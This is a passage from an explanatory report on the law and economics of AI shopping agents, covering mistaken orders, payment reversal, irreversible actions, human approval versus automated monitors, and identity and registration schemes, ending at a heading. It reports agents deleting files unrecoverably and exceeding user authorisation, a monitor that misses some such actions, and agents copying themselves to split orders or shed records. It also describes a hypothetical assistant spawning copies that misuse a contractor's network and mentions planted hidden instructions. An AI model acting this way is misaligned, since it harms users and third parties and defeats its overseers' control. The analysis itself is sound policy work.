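The rule is less helpful when the AI agent makes the mistake. The statute covers an error "made by the individual", and the comments say that it applies only to human errors, although Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads it as letting individuals avoid purchases made by their shopping software if they had no chance to correct an error. The comments call a program's mistake a system error and leave it to any security procedure the parties agreed on, or to the general law of mistake. If a shopper asks for one bell and her AI agent orders 11, she probably cannot use the individual's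 right to avoid the order. The bicycle maker cannot use it for the 10,000 brake pads either, because its program misread the instruction.

The case is harder when a shopper mistakenly types "11" into an AI agent run by a shopping platform. She made the error while using the platform's software, but the seller is a third company, which may have done nothing wrong. The drafters in 1999 apparently had only two parties in mind.

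### Getting the money back

People who cannot cancel a purchase may still be able to reverse the payment. With a chargeback, a cardholder asks the bank that issued the card to take the money back from the merchant's bank. The card networks set the grounds, such as fraud or goods that never arrived, and the merchant can contest the claim with evidence. Contesting a $40 chargeback may cost more than $40 in staff time, so the merchant may lose a sale it could legally defend.

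The usual grounds for disputing a purchase fit poorly when an AI agent misunderstood the buyer, because the merchant delivered exactly what the agent ordered. Visa's October 2026 rules add duties for companies that run shopping agents but no separate dispute rules for the agents' purchases, according to Chargeflow. Worldpay, a card processor, considers it largely unresolved whether the merchant, the bank or the platform should bear the loss from a disputed purchase, except in clear cases of fraud.

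The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rules, Regulation E, also protect American consumers who use debit cards and bank transfers. According to the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, a consumer may be liable for up to $50, up to $500 or an unlimited amount for an unauthorised transfer, depending on when the transfer occurs. Prompt reporting to the bank generally keeps liability low.

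However, under the federal regulations in the eCFR, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who spends more than the consumer allowed, in which case the consumer is fully liable.

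Lawyers disagree about how clearly this covers AI agents. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls the position between the user and the bank largely settled. It says that whoever gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the result unless the bank has been told that access was revoked or has breached its own security procedures. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks might have to cover AI agents' mistakes, because their liability for "errors" includes incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones. CBA, an American association of consumer banks, also finds it uncertain how the existing rules apply.

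The doubt comes partly from the word "person". If software is a tool, it cannot be a person to whom the consumer gave a password. But the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires that a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the AI agent is the consumer's tool, the consumer made the transfer, and the protection does not apply. Goodwin's conclusion therefore seems right for ordinary mistakes, whether the AI agent counts as a person or a tool. It is weaker when an attacker hijacks the AI agent, because the attacker is another person and the consumer never gave them a password.

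Regulation E protects only consumers' accounts, so it doesn't cover the bicycle maker's $5,000. The firm's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but the recipient may have to consent. Someone who receives money by mistake usually has to repay it, which helps if the firm can find them and they still have the money.

Cryptocurrency payments are harder to reverse. Once the network has confirmed a payment, neither the sender nor a bank can cancel it, and the sender gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. On Bitcoin, a payment becomes final gradually, because each new block of transactions makes the earlier ones harder to rewrite. Recipients of large sums often wait for six blocks, or about an hour. Companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can sometimes freeze them, but a freeze does not itself return anything to the sender.

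The law may still require the recipient to repay, but the bicycle maker may know the recipient only as a string of characters. Irreversible payments make sense for the firm's 2-cent address look-ups, where any dispute would cost more than the purchase, but less so for a prepaid wallet holding $5,000, so the firm should keep only a small balance there.

### How often AI agents do things that cannot be undone

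The largest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on the company's models. A tool call is a single step in which a model runs code, sends a message or uses other software. Claude judged each call from its context. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from systems that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic found that Claude often overestimated human involvement, so the 73% figure is probably too high.

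A share of 0.8% is small, but at that average rate an AI agent that made 100 calls a day would take about four irreversible actions every five days. The average may also be a poor guide to the bicycle maker's case. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, in which an AI agent may edit the same files repeatedly, and the sample gives such long jobs more weight than short ones. An AI agent that answers customers all day would have a much higher share if every email counts as irreversible.

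Anthropic could not tell whether a call was real or part of a simulation, link calls into whole tasks, or see whether a person checked the result later. Better logs would still not show whether an action can be undone, because that depends, legally and in practice, on contracts and costs that tool calls don't record. For example, a log may show that the AI agent ordered 500 cables but not that the supplier accepts returns for 30 days, or it may show a deletion but not the backup the firm made the night before.

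Studies of failures give a far higher figure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of those with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable (23% with total loss, 17% with partial loss), and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's because they measure how often known harm was permanent, not how often AI agents cause harm. People are also more likely to report a disaster than a deleted file they quickly restored.

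The share of irreversible actions may be growing. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of about 177,000 tools that developers offer to AI agents. Over 16 months, tools that can change something, rather than only read or observe, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. An agent that can only read has few ways to do permanent damage. However, many of the changes these tools make are easy to reverse, and a download does not show that anyone used the tool.

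### When approval is worth its cost

To decide whether a person should approve an action, the bicycle maker can compare the cost of checking with the expected loss that checking would prevent. That expected loss is the chance of an error, times the amount the firm couldn't recover after one, times the share of errors the person would catch.

Suppose the owner's time is worth $60 an hour and a careful check takes two minutes, so each one costs $2. It catches 80% of errors. The other numbers are also invented:

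| Action | Chance of an error | Unrecoverable loss | Expected loss | Saved by a careful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $90 | 2% | $90 | $1.80 | $1.44 |
| Cable order for $2,500, returns accepted for a fee | 1% | $400 | $4.00 | $3.20 |
| Cable order for $2,500, no returns | 1% | $1,250 | $12.50 | $10.00 |
| Payment of $5,000 to a new bank account | 0.5% | $5,000 | $25.00 | $20.00 |

Checking the refund costs more than it saves, but the other checks are worth their cost. The two cable orders have the same price and chance of error, and both create a contract. The check is worth about three times as much for one of them only because that supplier doesn't accept returns.

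The result depends heavily on how carefully the owner reads. If the owner gets 100 requests a day and catches only 10% of errors, a check on the returnable order saves 40 cents and a check on the other order saves $1.25. Only the check on the payment to a new account, which saves $2.50, is still worth its $2 cost. Adding approvals for trivial actions can therefore make approvals for important ones cost more than they save.

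Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people stop paying close attention to permission requests after approving many of them. It reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of requests, though most of those may have deserved approval.

Anthropic's alternative is an automated check by a second AI model. On 10,000 real actions by employees' coding agents, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it missed 17%, or about nine. Anthropic does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high. These error rates may not hold for purchases.

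Making the action reversible can be cheaper than either kind of check. Suppose the bicycle maker's AI agent runs 3,000 database commands a month, and one in 100,000 would destroy $40,000 worth of records. The expected loss is about $1,200 a month. Approving every command would cost $6,000 a month. A nightly backup might cost $30 a month and reduce the loss from each destructive command to $200 for re-entering data, bringing the total expected cost to about $36 a month.

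Zhong and colleagues applied this principle in a file system that holds back an AI agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the AI agents noticed the damage and reversed it themselves. On 112 routine tasks, users had to step in less often than before, and the success rate stayed the same. The bicycle maker could similarly hold orders until five o'clock, when the owner can review the whole day's list at once.

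The expected loss is an average, so it doesn't distinguish between many small losses and one that would bankrupt the firm. If the bicycle maker has $20,000 in the bank, it should have a person check any action that could cost $300,000, even if the expected loss is only 30 cents. The calculation also omits harm to people outside the firm. Wrong advice about a brake repair may badly harm the customer but cost the firm little if nobody sues.

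### A better measure of safeguards than of trade

Irreversibility doesn't separate internal tool use from economic action. Under this test, deleting the television edit would count as trade, but the French shopper's bicycle order would not, although it obliged a seller to deliver. The classification also changes for reasons unrelated to trade. If the bicycle maker negotiated a free right to return cables, its cable orders would stop counting, even though the supplier would still have to pack and ship the cables.

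Whether an action can be undone is more useful for deciding how closely to watch it, whichever side of the line it falls on. Anthropic's coding agent works roughly this way in its automatic mode. It edits files inside a project without a check by a second model, since the user can review those edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions. The second model does check commands that could delete shared data.

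There is still a serious argument for using irreversibility to draw the line. A contract that either side could cancel instantly at no cost would hardly bind anyone. Estoppel protects people who have changed their position for the worse, which matters most when they cannot easily change it back. Commitment and reliance may be only two common ways an action becomes hard to undo. If so, a deployer could replace both criteria with a single test of whether the action changes an outsider's position in a way the firm cannot put right. This test would catch the $5,000 payment, which both criteria miss, as well as a customer list sent to the wrong dealer.

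The reversibility test works only because it includes the word "outsider", which comes from the boundary criterion. It also requires facts that the deployer often lacks beforehand, such as whether a stranger will return the money or whether a cloud company has kept a copy. If only the buyer can cancel a sale, the sale would be economic for the seller but not for the buyer. A deployer can still use the test when an action reaches an outsider but involves no commitment or likely reliance, because the other criteria don't settle those cases.

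## Deciding whether the AI agent must be identified or registered

The bicycle maker's AI agent orders $40 worth of inner tubes on Monday and 200 frames for $40,000 on Tuesday. Each order creates a contract with another company, but in most places no law requires the firm to register the agent first. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, found no registration regime specifically for AI in the United States, though China registers algorithms and chatbots. Estonia's bill would at first cover only individuals. Senator Warner wants a federal registry, but none exists.

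Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but a customer who knows this may still not know whose system it is. A platform can demand more, as Amazon did when it told Perplexity to identify its AI agents openly, and can write that demand into its terms of use. For now, a deployer's duty to identify its AI agent is more likely to come from such terms than from a statute.

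One argument for a general duty to identify or register AI agents is that people need to know whom to sue. A supplier that wants to sue over an unpaid order needs the defendant's name and an address for the court papers. If the buyer is a company, the state's business register has both, and the supplier doesn't have to trace the shareholders. Hadfield argues that AI agents trading with little supervision will need similar public and lasting identification. She calls it "glib" to answer that the user is responsible, because the supplier may have no way to find out who the user is.

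That difficulty arises mainly when an unknown program places a plausible order and promises to pay in 30 days, and hardly at all when the AI agent orders through the bicycle maker's account and in its name. Proposals for registration differ mainly in which of these dealings they would cover. Hadfield has co-written three of the other proposals, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

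### Every contract, or only the significant ones

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the widest rule. A formally identified person or organisation would have to register an AI agent and become legally accountable for everything it does before the agent could enter into any contract or transaction.

This trigger is easy to apply. The inner tubes and the frames count, and so does a 2-cent address look-up that the AI agent buys from a new supplier. Merging customer records doesn't count. But the trigger only determines whether the AI agent must be registered. Once it is registered, the bicycle maker would be responsible for all its actions, including giving dangerous advice about brakes or wiping out somebody's warranty while merging records.

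Hadfield and Koh call the rule only one possible route and explain why it might fail. The law rarely holds people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent, and even the strict rules on defective products have exceptions. Users may also lose the ability to control the software as their instructions become vaguer ("go make $1 million"). The rule would change little for purchases, because the bicycle maker must already treat its program's unexpected orders as its own. It would change much more for accidents, where liability often depends on carelessness.

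*How to Count AIs*, by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes a narrower trigger. It would require registration for AI agents that take "economically significant actions", without specifying an amount. Elsewhere, the article applies the duty to "agentic, public-facing actions", which is a different test. An AI agent that tells customers a shop's opening hours is public-facing, but its answers are not economically significant.

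They also offer a lighter version that would apply only in certain fields, including finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, activities such as driving that endanger strangers, and industries where one side knows far more than the other. They later summarized their proposal in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, which calls for mandatory registration in "high-stakes domains like finance and healthcare". Under this version, registration would depend on the field rather than the amount spent, so an AI agent could buy $40,000 worth of bicycle frames without registering but might have to register to buy a $40 medical device.

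### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want a registry to do more than identify someone to sue. They imagine a household that asks its AI assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap models to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI calls, because the household's network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the program that approved the change.

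Thin identity is the problem of finding the human or company behind an AI agent. Solving it is similar to the checks banks make on their customers, and it is enough if the law's only aim is to make that human or company pay.

Thick identity means telling one AI agent from another, so that the law can penalize the one that misbehaved. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think this is necessary because an owner often cannot foresee or prevent what the software does, and in those cases fining the owner deters nothing. An AI agent needs money and computing power to reach its goals, so if it would lose them for misconduct, a capable agent should avoid misconduct, whether or not it feels anything about the loss. But the penalty has to fall on a stable unit with coherent goals, and it is hard to say whether 17 copies of an agent are one such unit or 17.

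Their answer is the A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An order from an A-corp would work like this:

1. The owner forms the A-corp. A public registry records the owner and a public key, and an AI manager receives the matching private key.
2. The manager issues tokens to other AI agents. These are digital passes with limits, such as permission to make purchases of up to $100.
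3. The purchasing agent signs the order and presents its token.
4. The supplier's software checks the signature and the permission against the registry, in a fraction of a second.

The registry could publish the terms of each permission, including the kind of goods, the maximum amount, the market and the expiry date. An order outside those terms would fail the check, as a card payment fails above the cardholder's limit. With a public limit of $2,500, the $20,000 order for brake pads would have been rejected. A mistaken order within the limit would still bind the A-corp, which could not argue that one of its AI agents had acted outside its job.

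The A-corp is also meant to produce thick identity without anyone having to count AI agents. An AI manager may lose the company's money if it shares its key with an agent that has different goals, so it has a reason to give broad permissions only to agents that share its goals. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money and disappear, and those that survive should behave like single agents with stable goals.

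This may take a while, and outsiders bear some of the losses in the meantime. Another problem is the gap between the thing that decides and the thing that pays, which Cowen and Pearson call the incidence problem in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*. The combination of model, code and context that approved a bad order may be gone by the time a court takes the A-corp's money.

Thin identity is enough for the bicycle maker's purchases. A supplier with an unpaid invoice wants a solvent buyer and doesn't care which copy of the software placed the order. The bicycle maker is already a registered company, so it only needs to be reliably linked to the order.

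### Schemes that leave the choice to the parties

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose such a link, based on an August workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and industry. A third-party registry would record an AI agent's principal and give the agent a pseudonymous identifier. Like a number plate, the identifier would mean little to a passer-by, but the registry could trace it to a person or company.

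The registry would also hold a profile of the AI agent, listing its models and their test results, its principal, the scope of its authority, and who granted that authority. A counterparty could ignore this information, check only that an identifier exists, or ask for particular items. More sensitive data would stay with a neutral third party, which would release it only through a legal process after the AI agent had caused harm.

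Hadfield and colleagues compare this to human life, where people show identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash in a shop. They suggest stricter requirements when an AI agent tries to open a bank account, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. They think industry could begin with existing technical standards, without new legislation or a new public body.

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, also relies on voluntary registration but offers legal rewards for it. The basic tier gives an AI agent a unique identifier. The standard tier gives it a defined legal status with certain protections. Werbach treats limited liability as an incentive to register, which a court could remove in cases of abuse. The full tier requires a surety bond, which guarantees money to pay claims, and a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read. Werbach expects the records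 to let insurers price the risk of AI agents, which would give firms a further reason to register.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, supply the vocabulary for much of this work. They distinguish linking an AI agent to a legal person, certifying facts about the agent, and giving it an identifier that carries both kinds of information. They leave where the law should require identifiers as an open research question. They are cautious about certificates because of TrustArc, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't carry out its checks. One study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

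Engineers are also writing technical schemes for identifying AI agents. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) describes a worldwide registry that gives each agent a permanent identifier. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards, and is not an adopted standard. The version of 27 October 2026 expires after six months, and under the terms on its cover page, it may be cited only as "work in progress".

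Drake's registry would help a supplier recognise an AI agent that had paid promptly before. It would not help the supplier find somebody to sue, because the central record must not contain the operator's contact details and an AI agent need not have a human operator.

### Two purchases under each scheme

| Scheme | What triggers registration | Who is registered | What others can see | Who must check | Sanction |
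|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Koh | Any contract or transaction | An accountable person or organisation, for each AI agent | Who is accountable | Not specified | Liability for all the agent's actions |
| Hadfield | Trading with a high degree of autonomy | An accountable person or business, or the agent itself if it becomes a legal person | A public name and an address for court papers | Counterparties | Loss of registration |
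| *How to Count AIs* | Economically significant actions, or certain fields | An A-corp and its human owners | Ownership, keys and permissions | Businesses and platforms | Shared liability, exclusion from payment systems, penalties for false credentials |
| Werbach | The registrant's choice, with tiers that follow risk | An AI agent with a defined legal status | An identifier, then further attributes | Nobody | Loss of limited liability, claims on the bond |
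| Hadfield and colleagues | A counterparty's request, with more detail for riskier deals | An AI agent tied to its principal | A pseudonym, and more on request | Nobody | Refusal to deal |
| Drake | None | An AI agent, with or without an operator | A permanent identifier and evidence about its hardware | Nobody | Refusal to deal |

The two orders would then go as follows:

| Scheme | $40 of inner tubes | $40,000 of frames |
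|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Koh | Register first | Register first |
| Hadfield | Register if the agent is autonomous enough, and the supplier checks | The same |
| *How to Count AIs*, full version | Unclear | Register, and the supplier checks |
| *How to Count AIs*, lighter version | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Werbach | A basic identifier, at most | A bond may be worth its price |
| Hadfield and colleagues | The supplier will probably not ask | The supplier will probably ask for the principal and proof of authority |
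| Drake | The supplier may check that it is the same agent as before | The supplier may insist on stronger proof |

Depending on the trigger, the same order for inner tubes could require registration with full accountability or no identification at all. To prepare for any of these schemes, a firm could keep a record of which AI agents can place orders, up to what amount and on whose authority. Every scheme that identifies a responsible person would need some of that information.

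### How the triggers compare with the four criteria

Hadfield and Koh's trigger is close to the binding-commitment criterion but somewhat broader, because the word "transaction" probably covers the $5,000 payment to the wrong bank account, which created no contract. The word does not obviously cover the $90 refund that the AI agent promised out of goodwill.

The boundary between internal use and market activity appears in Hadfield's concern with agents in markets and in the phrase "public-facing". Hadfield also makes autonomy a criterion, although contract law ignores it. This keeps vending machines off the register, but someone must decide how much autonomy is enough to require registration. Blycha and colleagues would extend registration to systems used inside a firm. They would register both AI systems and data assets, so the software that merges customer records and the customer database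 could both end up on the register. Hadfield's separate proposal to register the most advanced AI models leaves open whether a business should have to check a model that it downloads purely for its own use.

Three of the schemes use stakes, meaning how much damage an action could do. Stakes is not one of the four criteria, but it overlaps with irreversibility, since a mistake in synthesising biological material or a large payment to a stranger may be impossible to reverse. A $40,000 order with free returns is less dangerous than one might expect from its price.

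None of the triggers depends on whether someone relies on what the AI agent says. The closest is Chan and colleagues' suggestion to tag an agent's internet phone calls with the identity of the person controlling it, as a defence against scams. The gap matters little for a chat window on the bicycle maker's own website, because the customer already knows whom to complain to. But if an unknown AI agent phones her, says that her bicycle has been recalled and tells her to stop riding it, she may lose a week's earnings as a courier. She has not entered into any contract, so a contract trigger would not require the agent to be identified, and she would not know whom to blame.

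### Copies, sub-agents and split orders

A threshold gives people a reason to stay below it. If registration began at $1,000, the AI agent could make 1,000 copies of itself that each ordered $40 worth of frame parts. Banks face the same problem with cash. An American bank must report cash deposits of more than $10,000 in a day, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. The bank can add the deposits together because it knows whose account they went into. A seller could add up small orders from AI agents only if the agents had already identified themselves below the threshold. Giving every trading agent a cheap basic identifier, as in Werbach's lowest tier, would solve this problem, and the heavier duties could be reserved for larger totals.

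Within one A-corp, splitting achieves little, because every token traces back to the same key. But if the manager gives each of 400 copies a token to spend $100, together they can spend $40,000, so the company also needs a cap on its account. An owner might instead form many A-corps. *How to Count AIs* argues that each one would cost money to register and fund, and that running many at once would be clumsy. It gives the example of AT&T, which has not set up millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers.

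Pseudonyms make splitting easier to hide. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu call their identifiers "pairwise". In existing login systems, that means each website receives a different identifier for the same user, so websites cannot combine their data on that user. If the identifiers for AI agents worked the same way, only the registry could tell that ten $4,000 orders to ten different suppliers came from the same buyer.

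Drake's draft limits copies at its two highest levels of assurance by requiring a separate physical chip or security token for each identity. At a hypothetical price of $30 a token, 1,000 identities would cost $30,000. That would discourage someone from disguising a $40,000 order, though perhaps not a much larger one. The draft also has a level for software without special hardware, where a new identity costs almost nothing, so the protection depends on sellers refusing identities at that level.

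Sub-agents raise a related problem. The login tokens that programs use today work with one service at a time. Chan and colleagues explain that they cannot link sub-agents to the AI agent that created them or track one agent across several sellers. An identifier could do both. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu want it to record an agent's descent through copying, splitting and merging, and to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as 20 years.

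It is still unclear what should have its own entry. Blycha and colleagues define an AI agent so broadly that a copy counts as one, and so does a group of agents working together. By that definition, the household's 17 copies could be 17 agents, one agent, or both at once. For purchases, it makes more sense to register whatever holds the budget and let each copy use that identity, because a supplier can do little with the name of a copy that stopped existing before the frames left the warehouse.

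A register might also store an AI agent's history. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract by accident should be barred for good, and they warn that agents might erase or falsify their records. Copying an agent is an easier way to escape its record, since a copy with a new identity starts with a clean one. Drake addresses this by making identities permanent, so no one can delete an identity or give it to another agent, and a retired device can never support a new identity.

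A drawback of permanence is that nobody could revoke an identity in Drake's registry. Hadfield considers revocation one of the main benefits of registration. If counterparties had to check that an AI agent's registration was valid before each deal, an authority could shut a dangerous agent out of the market by cancelling its registration. In Drake's scheme, each seller would have to decide separately to stop dealing with the agent.

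### Whether sellers would check without being told to

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib accept that many sellers would want to see credentials anyway, particularly when they extend credit. But they think the law should eventually require registration, for four reasons:

- Some victims never dealt with the AI agent, such as a pedestrian hit by a car that it was driving.
- An AI agent may present false credentials.
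- Buyer and seller may both want secrecy, as in a sale of illegal goods.
- A seller may prefer not to know, because checking costs money and may drive customers away.

These are good reasons, but they apply to some sales more than others. The frame supplier could lose $40,000, so it will probably ask who is buying, but the seller of the inner tubes has been paid in advance and doesn't need to ask. Voluntary checks should mostly work when the person who could check is also the one who would lose money.

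The case of the pedestrian is the most convincing argument for compulsory registration. Hadfield similarly argues that private registries can govern only their own members and the parties to a deal. Anyone else needs a public register. But the pedestrian has no contract with anyone, so a rule that makes contracts the trigger for registration would miss such cases.

The full version of the compulsory scheme in *How to Count AIs* would also require businesses and platforms to verify an AI agent's credentials, and a seller who failed to do so could share liability for what the agent did. The state would then not have to police every AI agent itself, and the rule would also cover foreign agents that want to buy or sell in the country.

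A supplier often cannot tell whether an order came from an AI agent, an employee or an old reordering script. If it risks a penalty for every unregistered AI agent it misses, it has a strong reason to check everybody, although Arbel, Goldstein and Salib say that people who buy for themselves would face no new checks. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu concede that identity systems can burden people who have to prove they are not AI.

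Chan and colleagues doubt that sellers could demand an identifier from every program, because ordinary software doesn't have one. They suggest a separate channel for AI agents, with simpler pages and permission to make more requests per minute. These benefits would give agents a reason to use it, and a seller could ask for identification there without inconveniencing other visitors.

### What registration costs and reveals

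The checks may be cheap, but other requirements, especially a bond, take up a larger share of a small firm's spending. Suppose the full tier required a bond of $25,000 and the guarantor charged 2% a year, or $500. For a bicycle maker whose AI agent places 200 orders of $40 a year, that is more than 6% of the $8,000 it spends. For a firm that spends $4 million, it is about 0.01%. A bond that rose with annual spending would be fairer, though someone would have to track that spending.

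Making an AI agent's permissions public can weaken the buyer's bargaining position. If the registry shows that the agent may spend up to $40,000 on frames before 30 June, the supplier knows how far it can push the price and when the buyer will be in a hurry. The registry could instead return only yes or no when asked whether a particular order is allowed. A persistent supplier might still find the limit by asking about successive prices, so the registry would also have to restrict the number of questions.

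Owners may want privacy too. *How to Count AIs* compares its credential to a credit card. The shop sees that the card is valid, and the bank reveals the customer's name only when the law requires it. This privacy is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scheme, which requires owners of A-corps to disclose their ownership and record any change publicly. A supplier that knows an A-corp's number might easily be able to look up its owner.

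A company like the bicycle maker loses little from this, because its ownership may already be public. It matters more to a person whose AI agent buys medicines or political books. Chan and colleagues add that leaked records could show attackers which AI agents handle valuable transactions and which websites they visit. Attackers could then plant hidden instructions on those sites. Chan and colleagues conclude that linking an AI agent to a legal identity may not suit every use. The escrow that Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu propose protects buyers better than the credit card model, if the third party holding the data is harder to break into than the sellers would be.

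### AI agents that never register

Some AI agents will have nobody to register them. Cowen and Pearson call an agent "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its actions to an accountable person or institution. The agent's owner may have died, released it on purpose or hidden behind a shell company. They explore how a legal system could deal with such agents, but don't present their answer as a recommendation.

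Cowen and Pearson would enforce registration by putting pressure on everyone the AI agent needs. Companies that rent out the computing power an agent runs on could demand credentials. The law could also make people and firms liable for dealing with an unregistered agent. Cowen and Pearson borrow a comparison from the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who would treat such an agent as "presumptively unlawful", like a ship without a flag, which any port may turn away.

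They admit that this would leave gaps, because an AI agent could run on private hardware, steal credentials or find a provider that ignores the rules. The system would mainly cover agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with".

Broughel, in *operation chokepoint for ai agents*, replies that every regulation has this weakness. Criminals fake identities and set up shell companies, yet nobody proposes to abolish the rules that make banks identify their customers. Broughel judges a rule by whether it improves behaviour at the margin. But American officials once pressured banks to cut off lawful businesses such as payday lenders and gun dealers, so Broughel wants any rule that works through intermediaries to target conduct that nobody defends and to be adopted openly by legislators.

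An AI agent that rents thousands of chips under a stolen name would meet the first condition, but an unregistered agent that buys inner tubes and pays for them hardly would. This is another reason to require more for dangerous purchases and little for ordinary ones, even if a rule covering every contract would draw a clearer line.

Broughel also suggests a small fee on each transaction by an AI agent, which payment and computing companies would collect. The fee would be trivial at normal volumes but ruinous for an agent that sends millions of fraudulent requests. It would have to be very small, because although one cent would not affect the order for frames, it would raise the price of every 2-cent address look-up by 50%.

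Registration does not guarantee payment either. Cowen and Pearson point out that an AI agent could pay a person to open an account and act as its legal shield. The frame supplier would then find a real name on the register, sue that person, and discover that they have no money. For a $40,000 order on credit, a deposit or a bond would protect the supplier better than a name alone.

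## When an AI system would trade in its own name

Delaware and Argentina have drafted laws for companies that an AI system would run. Like the A-corp, such a company would be an economic actor in the legal sense, so its contracts would usually bind the company rather than the person or firm behind it.

Suppose the bicycle maker puts $40,000 into a new, separate company, run by an AI agent, that sells helmets to shops. The helmet company orders $50,000 worth of helmets on 30 days' credit. It sells them for only $20,000 and spends $50,000 on advertising, so it has $10,000 left when payment is due.

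If the AI agent had placed the order on the bicycle maker's behalf, the bicycle maker would owe the $50,000, because the law attributes the order to the firm that uses the software. Because the helmet company is a separate company, the supplier has to sue it instead, and it has only $10,000.

Suppliers routinely face the same problem with limited liability companies run by people, and they protect themselves by asking for a deposit, payment in advance or a guarantee from the owner. A human manager who lies to get credit may also face a lawsuit or prosecution, even if the company is broke. When an AI agent makes the decisions, there may be no such manager, so the supplier depends more on what the company owns, who has to add money if it runs short, and how much of this anyone can check before the helmets are shipped.

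### Delaware's bill and its status

More than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware, and their taxes and fees provide about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). At first, AICs could exist only in a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which a committee of officials, lawyers and technologists could exempt them from some state rules.

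A state committee on business uses of AI proposed the draft. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, was the principal drafter. The software company Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. State Representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware that the General Assembly would not consider the proposal until 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

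### Who runs an AIC and who can bind it

The draft defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts on "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision or intervention. This definition is narrower than that of "electronic agent" in the older statutes, a term that covers a vending machine. A program might fall outside the draft's definition if its owner reviewed every order.

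Each AIC has one owner, called the member. The member may be an individual or a Delaware company but not another AIC, which prevents chains of AICs owning one another. During the trial, only companies and other organisations could apply, so the bicycle maker could own an AIC, but the person who owns the business could not own one personally.

The member appoints an AI agent as manager, and § 81-301 makes the manager "an agent of the AIC". For this purpose the draft treats the software as a person. That reverses the Restatement's position that a program is only an instrument, so the law of authority applies again. Suppose the AIC's operating agreement, the private document that sets its internal rules, caps orders at $30,000. The $50,000 helmet order then exceeds the manager's actual authority. The supplier could probably still rely on apparent authority, because the bicycle maker made the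 software the manager and managers commonly place orders.

The supplier may be worse off if it has seen the operating agreement. Under § 81-103, outsiders who received a copy of the agreement are deemed to know what it contains, so a supplier with a copy could hardly claim it believed the authority extended beyond the cap. If the AIC escaped the contract on that ground, the supplier would have nobody to hold liable for the amount above the cap. Chesterman raised the same difficulty about treating software as a legal agent.

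The AIC's public filing causes a similar problem. It must contain a reasonably detailed statement of purpose, and the AIC has power to act only within that purpose. Outsiders are deemed to know everything in the filing, whether or not they have read it. If a company formed to sell helmets buys $50,000 worth of computer chips, it might argue that it had no power to buy them and that the chip seller should have known. The draft does not settle whether such a contract would be valid.

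Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that an AIC could sue at the AI agent's direction. But under § 81-702, only the member may start a case in the AIC's name.

### What the AI agent is presumed to know and intend

Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or meant, and they are hard to apply when a program made the decision. Under the draft, an AI agent and its AIC are presumed to know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. The agent is also presumed to have intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent individual would have foreseen.

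These presumptions would help with the problem of mistaken prices, which divided the judges in the Quoine case. If an AIC's software bought 40 bicycles at $9 each, the AIC would be presumed to know that the price was a mistake, provided the software could work this out from what it had learned, and nobody would have to examine what the programmer knew. The rule may go too far, though, since a large AI model can derive an enormous number of facts from its training, most of them irrelevant to its task.

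In the helmet case, the supplier could argue that the AI agent ordered on credit knowing the company wouldn't be able to pay, but that claim would be weak because the company had $40,000 when it ordered. If the company had been nearly broke, the presumption would have made fraud easier to prove against the AIC. But the presumption covers the AI agent and the AIC, not the bicycle maker, so the supplier could win a fraud claim and still collect only from a company with $10,000.

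### What an outsider learns before dealing with an AIC

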